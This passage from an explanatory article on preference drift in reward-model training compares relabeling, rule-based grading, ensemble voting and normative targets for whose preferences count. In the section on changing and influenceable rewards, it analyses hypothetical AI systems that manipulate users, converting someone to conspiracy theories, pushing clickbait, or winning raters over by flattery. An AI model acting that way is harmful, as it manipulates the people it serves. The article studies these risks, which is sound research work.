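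The grader also needs the right rules for each prompt. Mu and colleagues used a model to sort the prompts by the kind of response they called for. Human labelers agreed with the model on 85% of the prompts it marked for compliance and 90% of those it marked for a brief refusal. A sorting mistake applies the wrong rules to every response to that prompt. If the model marked a request for compliance when it should be refused, the policy would learn to answer it.

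### Giving the rules to the reward model

Another way to avoid refitting is to train a reward model that reads the rules along with the conversation. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. When the rules change, the developer edits their text and the model scores the same responses differently.

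To teach the model to pay attention to the rules, they kept real conversations and varied the rules around them. A language model might propose a new rule that makes an acceptable response unacceptable, so the same response appears in training with both labels. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule and trained the model to score a response lower under the stricter one. They discarded pairs of rules when a statistical test couldn't confirm which was stricter, because the language model that wrote them didn't always follow instructions. On a benchmark of rules it hadn't seen, the model reached an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 87% for the best of the seven other models tested. On a harder benchmark it reached 75.8%, against 73.4%.

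Jiang and colleagues also tested how a model's labels changed when they deleted or reversed a rule. The model marked 84% of responses that broke a single rule as unsafe. It still marked about 72% as unsafe after they deleted the rule, but only about 14% after they replaced it with one that explicitly allowed the content. The model had learned common safety norms from its training data and applied them when no rule covered the content. On topic A, a developer who only deletes the old rule favoring caution might therefore see little change. The new guidelines would have to state that direct answers are preferred.

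### New labels for HH-RLHF

Rule-Based Rewards and the configurable reward model change the scores but not the stored labels. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* rewrites the labels using five rules chosen for each pair from a pool of 100. The researchers selected that pool from 400 rules written by GPT-4, dropping those that overlapped.

A language model first scored sample responses from 0 to 1 on all 100 rules. For each pair, the researchers picked the five rules where the two responses' scores differed most, with a bonus for rules relevant to the prompt. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the Rule Adapter, to predict these choices, so later pairs need scores on only five rules. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gives those scores, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

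The researchers relabeled random samples of HH-RLHF this way, trained some reward models on the new labels and others on the original human labels, and tested them all on the safety part of RewardBench.

| Training pairs | Labels | Overall safety score | Questions that call for a refusal ("Do Not Answer") | Safe questions that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rules | 93.6 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
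| 1,000 | Human | 92.4 | 76.1 | 95.8 |
| 5,000 | Rules | 93.7 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2 | 72.8 | 94.0 |

The new labels raised the overall score by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but they also made the reward model more cautious. With 5,000 pairs, it was 17 points better at preferring refusals on the "Do Not Answer" questions and 4 points worse at preferring an answer to safe questions. The paper's main reward model was trained from an existing model that already scored 92.7. If the HH-RLHF models also started there, training on the new labels would have raised the score by only one point, while training on the human labels would have lowered it by one and a half.

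One would expect this shift toward caution from a pool made up only of safety rules. On topic A, the cautious answer would probably score higher on most of them, and no rule would reward a direct answer for being useful. Relabeling would then reproduce the outdated preference in the new labels. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, choosing the rules with the largest score differences makes the labels as informative as possible about people's true preferences. But the proof takes the pool as given, so it offers no protection against an outdated or one-sided pool.

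### Challenging old labels after a policy change

HH-RLHF's guidelines didn't change between the two sets of labels, so the experiment measures label quality, not response to drift. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies actual policy changes in the review of online ads at Tencent. The new policies restrict, for example, tutoring ads that play on parents' anxiety and ads that make people feel bad about their looks. Old ads that reviewers had marked compliant may break the new rules, and the company had only a few ads labeled under those rules.

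Their system first trains a model on the new labels mixed with about 40% of the old data. It then has models argue over the old labels:

1. The model in training acts as prosecutor and argues that an old ad breaks a new policy.
2. A stronger model acts as defender and argues that the ad complies.
3. A third model, the umpire, looks up the relevant policy clauses and similar ads with new labels, then decides on a label and writes out its reasoning.
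4. The model in training earns a reward for matching the umpire's label and for reasoning in a similar way.

A final stage repeats the debate for ads that the model being trained labeled compliant but rated fairly likely to break a new policy. The model presents its reasons for doubting that label, alongside a separate prosecutor and defender.

The table shows each model's recall (the share of violations it caught) and precision (the share of ads it flagged that were violations). All five models have the same 8-billion-parameter base.

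| Training | Recall, all old policies | Recall, new policies | Precision, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 85.8% | 44.3% | 37.4% |
| New labels only | 43.2% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| New labels, with 40% replay | 78.5% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| New labels, with elastic weight consolidation | 79.4% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| ARGUS | 84.1% | 83.6% | 79.5% |

Replay and elastic weight consolidation prevented most of the forgetting but did slightly worse on the new policies than training on the new labels alone, as one would expect if they also preserve outdated labels. ARGUS forgot less and did better on the new policies. On a public dataset of Chinese memes, with one category treated as a new policy, it caught 48% of the new violations, compared with 41% for elastic weight consolidation.

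Ji and colleagues also ran ARGUS on a small share of live traffic. The rate of missed violations fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the share of ads that needed no human review rose from 68.5% to 76.2%. The share of compliant ads wrongly flagged fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. People checked the errors, so these results are better evidence of agreement with current judgments than a benchmark score. But ARGUS also uses reinforcement learning and help from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting labels.

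Advertising review is also an easier case than preference data in two ways. First, each ad has a separate label for each policy, so a new policy leaves the existing labels correct. A preference pair has one label that sums up every guideline, and a new rule can reverse it. Second, the new advertising policies only add prohibitions, so every outdated label is wrong in the same direction and it is clear what the prosecutor should argue. Topic A involves a relaxed standard, and the results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to adjust to a rule's removal than to follow an explicit new rule.

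### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

Liu and colleagues combined model labels with human ones at a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, people labeled some pairs and language models labeled others. The team showed each model similar pairs that people had labeled before it judged a new one. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, with the responses in random order, and the team combined their votes.

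The second stage used no new human labels. The language models judged only the pairs whose existing label disagreed with the best reward model from the first stage. The team also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified labels only. They kept a pair from the unverified pool only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

Most of this is filtering, but Liu and colleagues also reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels wouldn't have helped, so many of the discarded labels must have been backwards, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

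In a one-round test starting from the same seed data, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs added 0.9 points to their gain. These examples may convey things that nobody wrote into the guidelines, but only if people labeled them recently.

If the gold model were applied to drift and its human labels were current, it would correctly delete the 560 old labels for the cautious answer on topic A, because it would score the direct answer higher. It would have no human labels on topic B. If it generalized from topic A that raters now prefer helpful answers to guarded ones, it would reject the 90 labels for refusal, and reversing them would produce 90 labels for compliance that no rater gave.

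### Labels that are too consistent

Even a grader that reads the new guidelines correctly can distort the reward model. On topic A, current raters choose the direct answer 80% of the time, but a grader that applies a clear rule would choose it every time. If a developer relabels the 700 old pairs with this grader and keeps the 300 new labels, 940 of the 1,000 labels (94%) will favor the direct answer.

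| Old labels on topic A | Labels for the direct answer | Score gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled by current raters | 80% | 1.39 |
| Relabeled by a perfectly consistent grader | 94% | 2.75 |
| Relabeled by the grader, with 80% weight on its choice | 80% | 1.39 |

In the last row, each relabeled pair counts as 0.8 of a vote for the direct answer and 0.2 of a vote for the cautious one. The developer can get the 0.8 from new human labels on the topic. The grader's probabilities can't replace those labels, because they measure how likely a proposition is to be true according to the grader, not how many raters would agree with the choice. A grader can assign a 99% probability that an answer is direct even if raters are evenly split on whether they want a direct answer.

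Overstating the gap does little harm on topic A, where the direct answer should be preferred anyway. It does more harm when a policy has to weigh one preference against another, because the reward model would give too much weight to whatever the rules cover.

### Voting by models trained on the old labels

A developer without written rules can also use reward models to correct the data they were trained on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the preferred and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had trained on the rater's choice.

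Many of those labels look wrong. In one pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the preferred response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gives sensible advice. To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation data and sorted the pairs by average gap. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% near zero and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the most negative gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Wang and colleagues propose reversing the labels that look wrong and softening the ambiguous ones.

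The vote detects labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so it works if the rest of the data is right. On topic A, all ten models would learn the outdated preference from the same pooled labels. Adding more models wouldn't help, because they differ only in the order of their training data. Reversing every label that the vote opposed would change the 240 new labels from favoring the direct answer to favoring the cautious one. The label flipping by Xu and colleagues would do the same.

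A vote can also undo earlier relabeling. Suppose a grader has switched some of the old pairs to the direct answer before the vote. Relabeling a randomly chosen pair adds 0.8 labels for that answer on average, so the two answers are tied after 150 pairs. If the grader has relabeled only 100, then 46% of the labels favor the direct answer, and the vote would reverse all of them, including those on new pairs. If the grader has relabeled 200, the vote would instead reverse every remaining label for the cautious answer. A developer who wants to clean up noise with a vote should first correct or remove the outdated labels, then hold a separate vote for each guideline version.

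### Checking the grader against current raters

A grader may have preferences that nobody wrote into the rules. Mu and colleagues warn that moving judgments from people to models can magnify the models' biases, and their results depended on the choice of grader. They used a model trained only to be helpful because it was more precise at identifying disallowed content. Bias is harder to notice if the developer uses the same grader to train and evaluate the policy, since a mistake introduced in training then counts as a success in evaluation.

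Benchmarks don't settle whether a model can relabel old pairs when guidelines change. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks. The gains from relabeling HH-RLHF come from the safety part of RewardBench. Even if they carried over to other benchmarks, every benchmark's labels are fixed at a particular date, so a model can improve on one while agreeing less with current raters. The high F1 score for Rule-Based Rewards shows that the model followed the policy, but not that users or ordinary raters preferred its answers, because the judges were researchers who knew the policy extremely well.

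A more direct check is to have current raters label a random sample of the relabeled pairs without seeing the grader's choice. The sample can be small if the preference has completely reversed. Suppose 80% of raters now prefer the direct answer. A grader that also prefers it should agree with them on about 16 of 20 pairs, while one that still prefers the cautious answer should agree on about four. The first grader would match raters on ten or fewer pairs less than 0.3% of the time. Twenty labels per topic would cost $2 to $14 at the rates Liu and colleagues paid, a small fraction of the cost of having people relabel everything. Detecting a partial shift in preferences would take a much larger sample.

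The check is particularly useful for changes that nobody has written down. Suppose raters grow tired of answers that open by praising the question, but the guidelines don't mention it. A grader that applies the guidelines would miss the change and keep the old labels, as would sorting pairs by guideline version. Writing a rule afterward works if someone notices the change and can describe it. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective qualities, such as what makes an essay good, and suggest using rules for what people can state clearly and human comparisons for the rest. Those comparisons still go out of date, and the developer has no rule to update for the qualities they cover.

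## Should current preferences override earlier ones?

Discounting, retirement and relabeling all treat the current judgment as the target. On topic A, a remedy succeeds if the reward model predicts an 80% preference for the direct answer, and the 560 old labels for the cautious answer count as outdated. Accuracy can't show whether this is the right target, because the developer has to decide whose labels to measure it against.

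### Reasons to follow current raters

The model answers people who use it now. If today's users judge topic A as current raters do, always giving the cautious answer goes against the wishes of four in five of them, and it doesn't help them that earlier raters would have approved.

Developers also revise guidelines because of what they learn. Suppose a company finds that its rule on caution made the chatbot withhold safe medical information. Raters who followed the old rule could not take this into account, so their labels reflect less knowledge as well as a different standard.

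Some old labels were wrong from the start, like the HH-RLHF label that preferred "That's a tough one" to sensible study advice. Weighting old and new labels equally keeps such mistakes in training indefinitely. But new batches contain mistakes too, so this supports correcting errors of any age rather than preferring recent labels.

### When a recent shift is a poor guide

The argument from current users only works if raters resemble users. A developer who changes contractors replaces the raters but not the users. Suppose half of today's users judge topic A like the old pool and half like the new one. Support for the direct answer among users would be 50%, but an estimate from the new batch alone would be 80%. Discounting labels by date would reduce the influence of a group that still uses the model. Son and colleagues list changes in the surveyed population among the causes of drift, but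 their loss discounts old labels the same way whatever the cause.

The new labels may also come from a less careful pool of raters. Random clicking, like the labeling bug considered earlier, would weaken a majority without reversing it, but inattentive raters may instead rely on a cue such as length. If the direct answers on topic A are shorter and real preferences haven't changed, 75% of the new labels would have to come from raters who always pick the shorter answer, which is hard to believe. On a closely divided topic, far fewer such raters could reverse the apparent majority. If 45% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer, its share would rise to 55% if 18% of the whole pool chose by length.

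The shift may also be temporary. Suppose support for direct answers follows a news story and fades within months. A developer who archived the old batch could restore it at once, but one who deleted it would be left with 300 labels that are now also outdated, and would need more than 300 equally lopsided new ones before the cautious answer came out ahead again.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of the problem. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function, which scores each action in each situation. They replace it with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is a person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. An action a can change this state along with the outside situation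 s, according to the probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" models changing preferences as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state. Because two cognitive states can assign different rewards to the same action, there may be no single best policy until someone chooses which state's reward function to use. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every state the person could reach.

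In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He scores the first exposure at −100 and, once he believes, each further exposure at +100. If Bob scores each exposure by his preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the best policy is to convert him, against his original wishes. If his original preferences are used to score every exposure, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, using his original preferences makes it best to keep him one.

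Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and find a problem with each.

| Target | Whose judgment counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views and leave the later person miserable |
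| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still rewards quick manipulation, and limits what the system can do |
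| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Someone has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state's, and none may do worse than without the AI | May allow only doing nothing |

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can still manipulate a person, even though changing the person's mind can't change the score. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. The assistant persuades him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

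Having the system plan over a shorter period doesn't settle the matter either. It would then leave Bob alone, because converting him only becomes worthwhile at the third step. But clickbait earns a reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so the system would avoid it only by planning further ahead.

These examples are deliberately tiny, and the analysis assumes the developer knows every reward function and how it changes. Most of the framework concerns one person interacting with a system over time. Carroll and colleagues suggest θ could also describe the combined preferences of a society, which is closer to the situation of a developer with several years of comparisons.

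Standard RLHF can be considered similar to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. This could explain why training can produce flattery, since anything that wins the rater over by the end counts in the response's favor.

Son and colleagues place NS-DPO, their discounted form of DPO, closest to two of the eight targets. It resembles privileged reward because they decided that present preferences matter most. It resembles initial reward because the developer trains the model once and then deploys it, so future users get a model aligned with past preferences. Their regret bound measures how well the method serves present preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences should take priority. Developers who retire or relabel older data also put present preferences first. Pooling all labels equally avoids choosing a date, but budgets and delivery schedules then determine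 how much each period counts.

### When earlier assistants shaped the raters

Many raters presumably use chatbots themselves, so earlier models may have influenced their current preferences. Suppose that on topic A, support for the direct answer would have risen from 20% to 60% without this influence, and that growing used to direct chatbots added another 20 points, bringing it to 80%. Under a natural shifts reward, the target would be 60%, which matches neither batch. Discounting older data gives more weight to the influenced judgments, and retaining it preserves the earlier judgments whether or not they were better.

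Regular updates could also make a small initial lead grow. Suppose 60% of raters prefer direct answers, the policy always gives the majority's choice, and each round of use leads a tenth of the raters who disagree to adopt that preference. After ten rounds, 86% would prefer direct answers. Had support started at 40%, it would have fallen to 14%. A repeat test would correctly find drift each time, and each new batch would accurately record raters' current preferences. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not prevent lock-in, because people may repeat the preferences they have been led to. Keeping the old labels in training wouldn't stop the process, since they also favor the majority's choice, but comparing the dated batches would reveal it.

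Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model such a loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI system all estimate the same unknown number. Each person combines their own observations with the system's estimate, and the system combines everyone's estimates. Neither side allows for the fact that its own earlier opinion is part of what it hears back, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. With N − 1 people, a weight λ₁ that the system gives each person and a weight λ₂ that each person gives the system, the estimates are certain to miss the true value if

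(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The result applies only partly to preferences, because they may have no true value to miss. The double counting still applies if a developer treats labels from people who use its models as independent evidence of what people want.

The same paper looks for the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. The researchers measured how varied the ideas were in messages about morality, politics or religion. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence early-stage because something else could have changed at the same times. The messages also show what people write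 about, not how they would compare two answers.

### What experiments have measured

The experimental evidence that assistants change people's preferences is real but thin, and most of it concerns companionship and emotional support.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

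| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

All three groups used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how using it compares with not using it. But because participants were randomly assigned, the results are good evidence that the kind of conversation matters. The answers are self-reported, and 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the study.

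Shi and colleagues also had people share an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Judging by the participant counts, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI beforehand. Most of the gap therefore came from people who switched to preferring a human listener after talking to one.

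In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday and rated it after each conversation. Versions that sought a relationship started 11 points ahead on a 100-point scale for engagement, but their lead fell to 4 points by the 20th session. Ratings of helpfulness showed no such change. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate how much people will approve of this behavior in the long run.

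In this case, exposure arguably made the ratings better informed. But participants also reported more sadness each week when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the versions that sought a relationship. Over time, they found those versions less engaging but missed them more, so it isn't obvious which reaction a developer should train on. Newer ratings wouldn't necessarily help, because the raters may still be new to the style they are judging.

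Two other three-week studies report related effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people's attraction to a chatbot fell over seven short conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title.

Raters may also see model output while they work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studies crowdworkers who see a language model's suggestions while labeling subjective material, and how treating their labels as ground truth affects evaluations of such models. Annotators in Liu and colleagues' Skywork project also used language models, and their labels produced better reward models, so banning such help could lower quality.

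Neither Shi et al. nor Kirk et al. had people compare the same two answers before and after using an assistant. A developer could run that experiment by randomly assigning some raters to use its chatbot for a month and having all the raters label the same old pairs at the start and end. Even an effect as large as the roughly 13-point gap between Shi et al.'s personal and non-personal groups would explain only about a fifth of the 60-point shift on topic A.

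### Keeping both sets of labels

A developer can keep both old and new labels, with their dates, and postpone choosing between them. Storage costs little, but adding the date to the prompt didn't meaningfully help DPO, so the developer would probably need to train a separate reward model for each period on less data.

ParetoUD suggests how to use two such models. The developer would change the policy only if the new behavior scored at least as well as the present one under both. On topic A, any move between cautious and direct answers pleases one group and displeases the other, so the policy would stay as it is. This strongly favors whatever the policy already does. A direct answer with a one-line warning might satisfy both groups, but the developer would need new comparisons from both to check, and the former raters may no longer be available.

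### Asking for reasons

Another compromise is to accept a reversal only when there is a reason for it. On topic A, the new guidelines could provide that reason if they explain why the rule changed. If the contractor had changed but the guidelines had not, the developer would wait before accepting the reversal. It could then show former raters any new information, have them judge a sample of the pairs, and accept the reversal if they changed their judgments too.

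Carroll and colleagues discuss two ideas behind this test, though they don't propose the test itself. One is that only some preference changes are legitimate, although philosophers still disagree about which. The other is that people have preferences about how their own preferences change, which the paper's framework can't yet represent directly.

The test has three main costs:

- While the developer waits, the model goes against what most current raters want.
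- People are poor witnesses to their own reasons. In Wu's experiment, many participants defended choices they hadn't made.
- Whoever writes the guidelines gains power over everyone else, because a change that raters feel but can't explain would never count.

The rule also favors the older view, because nobody asked the original raters for their reasons. A fairer version would require reasons for both views, but developers can rarely get them for labels collected years ago.

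### Following the trend of moral change

If both past and present judgments may be wrong, a developer could try to predict where preferences are heading. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment and built a set of tests for it in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral blind spots, which could prevent progress like the abolition of slavery.

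They further trained Llama 3 models on historical texts, one century at a time from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for people of each period. A questionnaire measures each model's values on 19 dimensions. In the first test, Follow, the aligned model has to match each century's values as they change. In Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the historical model also learns from the AI's outputs, to simulate influence in both directions.

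The simplest methods train on each century's preferences in turn. The extrapolative methods extend the trend and train on predicted labels. They need labels from every period on the same pairs, which is what relabeling produces if the developer keeps the old labels. Each label is +1 or −1, and a straight-line extrapolation gives

predicted label = 2 × latest label − previous label.

Linear extrapolation from a pair's old label to its new one leaves a pair that stayed at +1 unchanged but gives +3 to a pair that moved from −1 to +1, so the second pair counts three times as much, even if the flip was random. If the noise in the two labels is independent, the predicted label has five times the variance of a single label. On topic A, where the share of raters preferring the direct answer rose from 20% to 80%, extrapolation predicts a share of 140%.

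The table shows the results with DPO. In the first two tests, each century's model builds on the one before. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the latest preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Only second-order extrapolation helped, and only on the Coevolve test. With RLHF the methods ranked differently, and both extrapolative methods failed the Coevolve test because training broke the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

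They also say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. But Predict gives more weight to later centuries, so a society that became crueler would count as having progressed. This extends the preference for present values to future ones. In practice, the historical models reflect their periods' values only weakly, and the texts are almost entirely in English. The tests have one step per century, while a preference dataset may cover only a few years, which is too short to tell a moral trend from a temporary shift in opinion.
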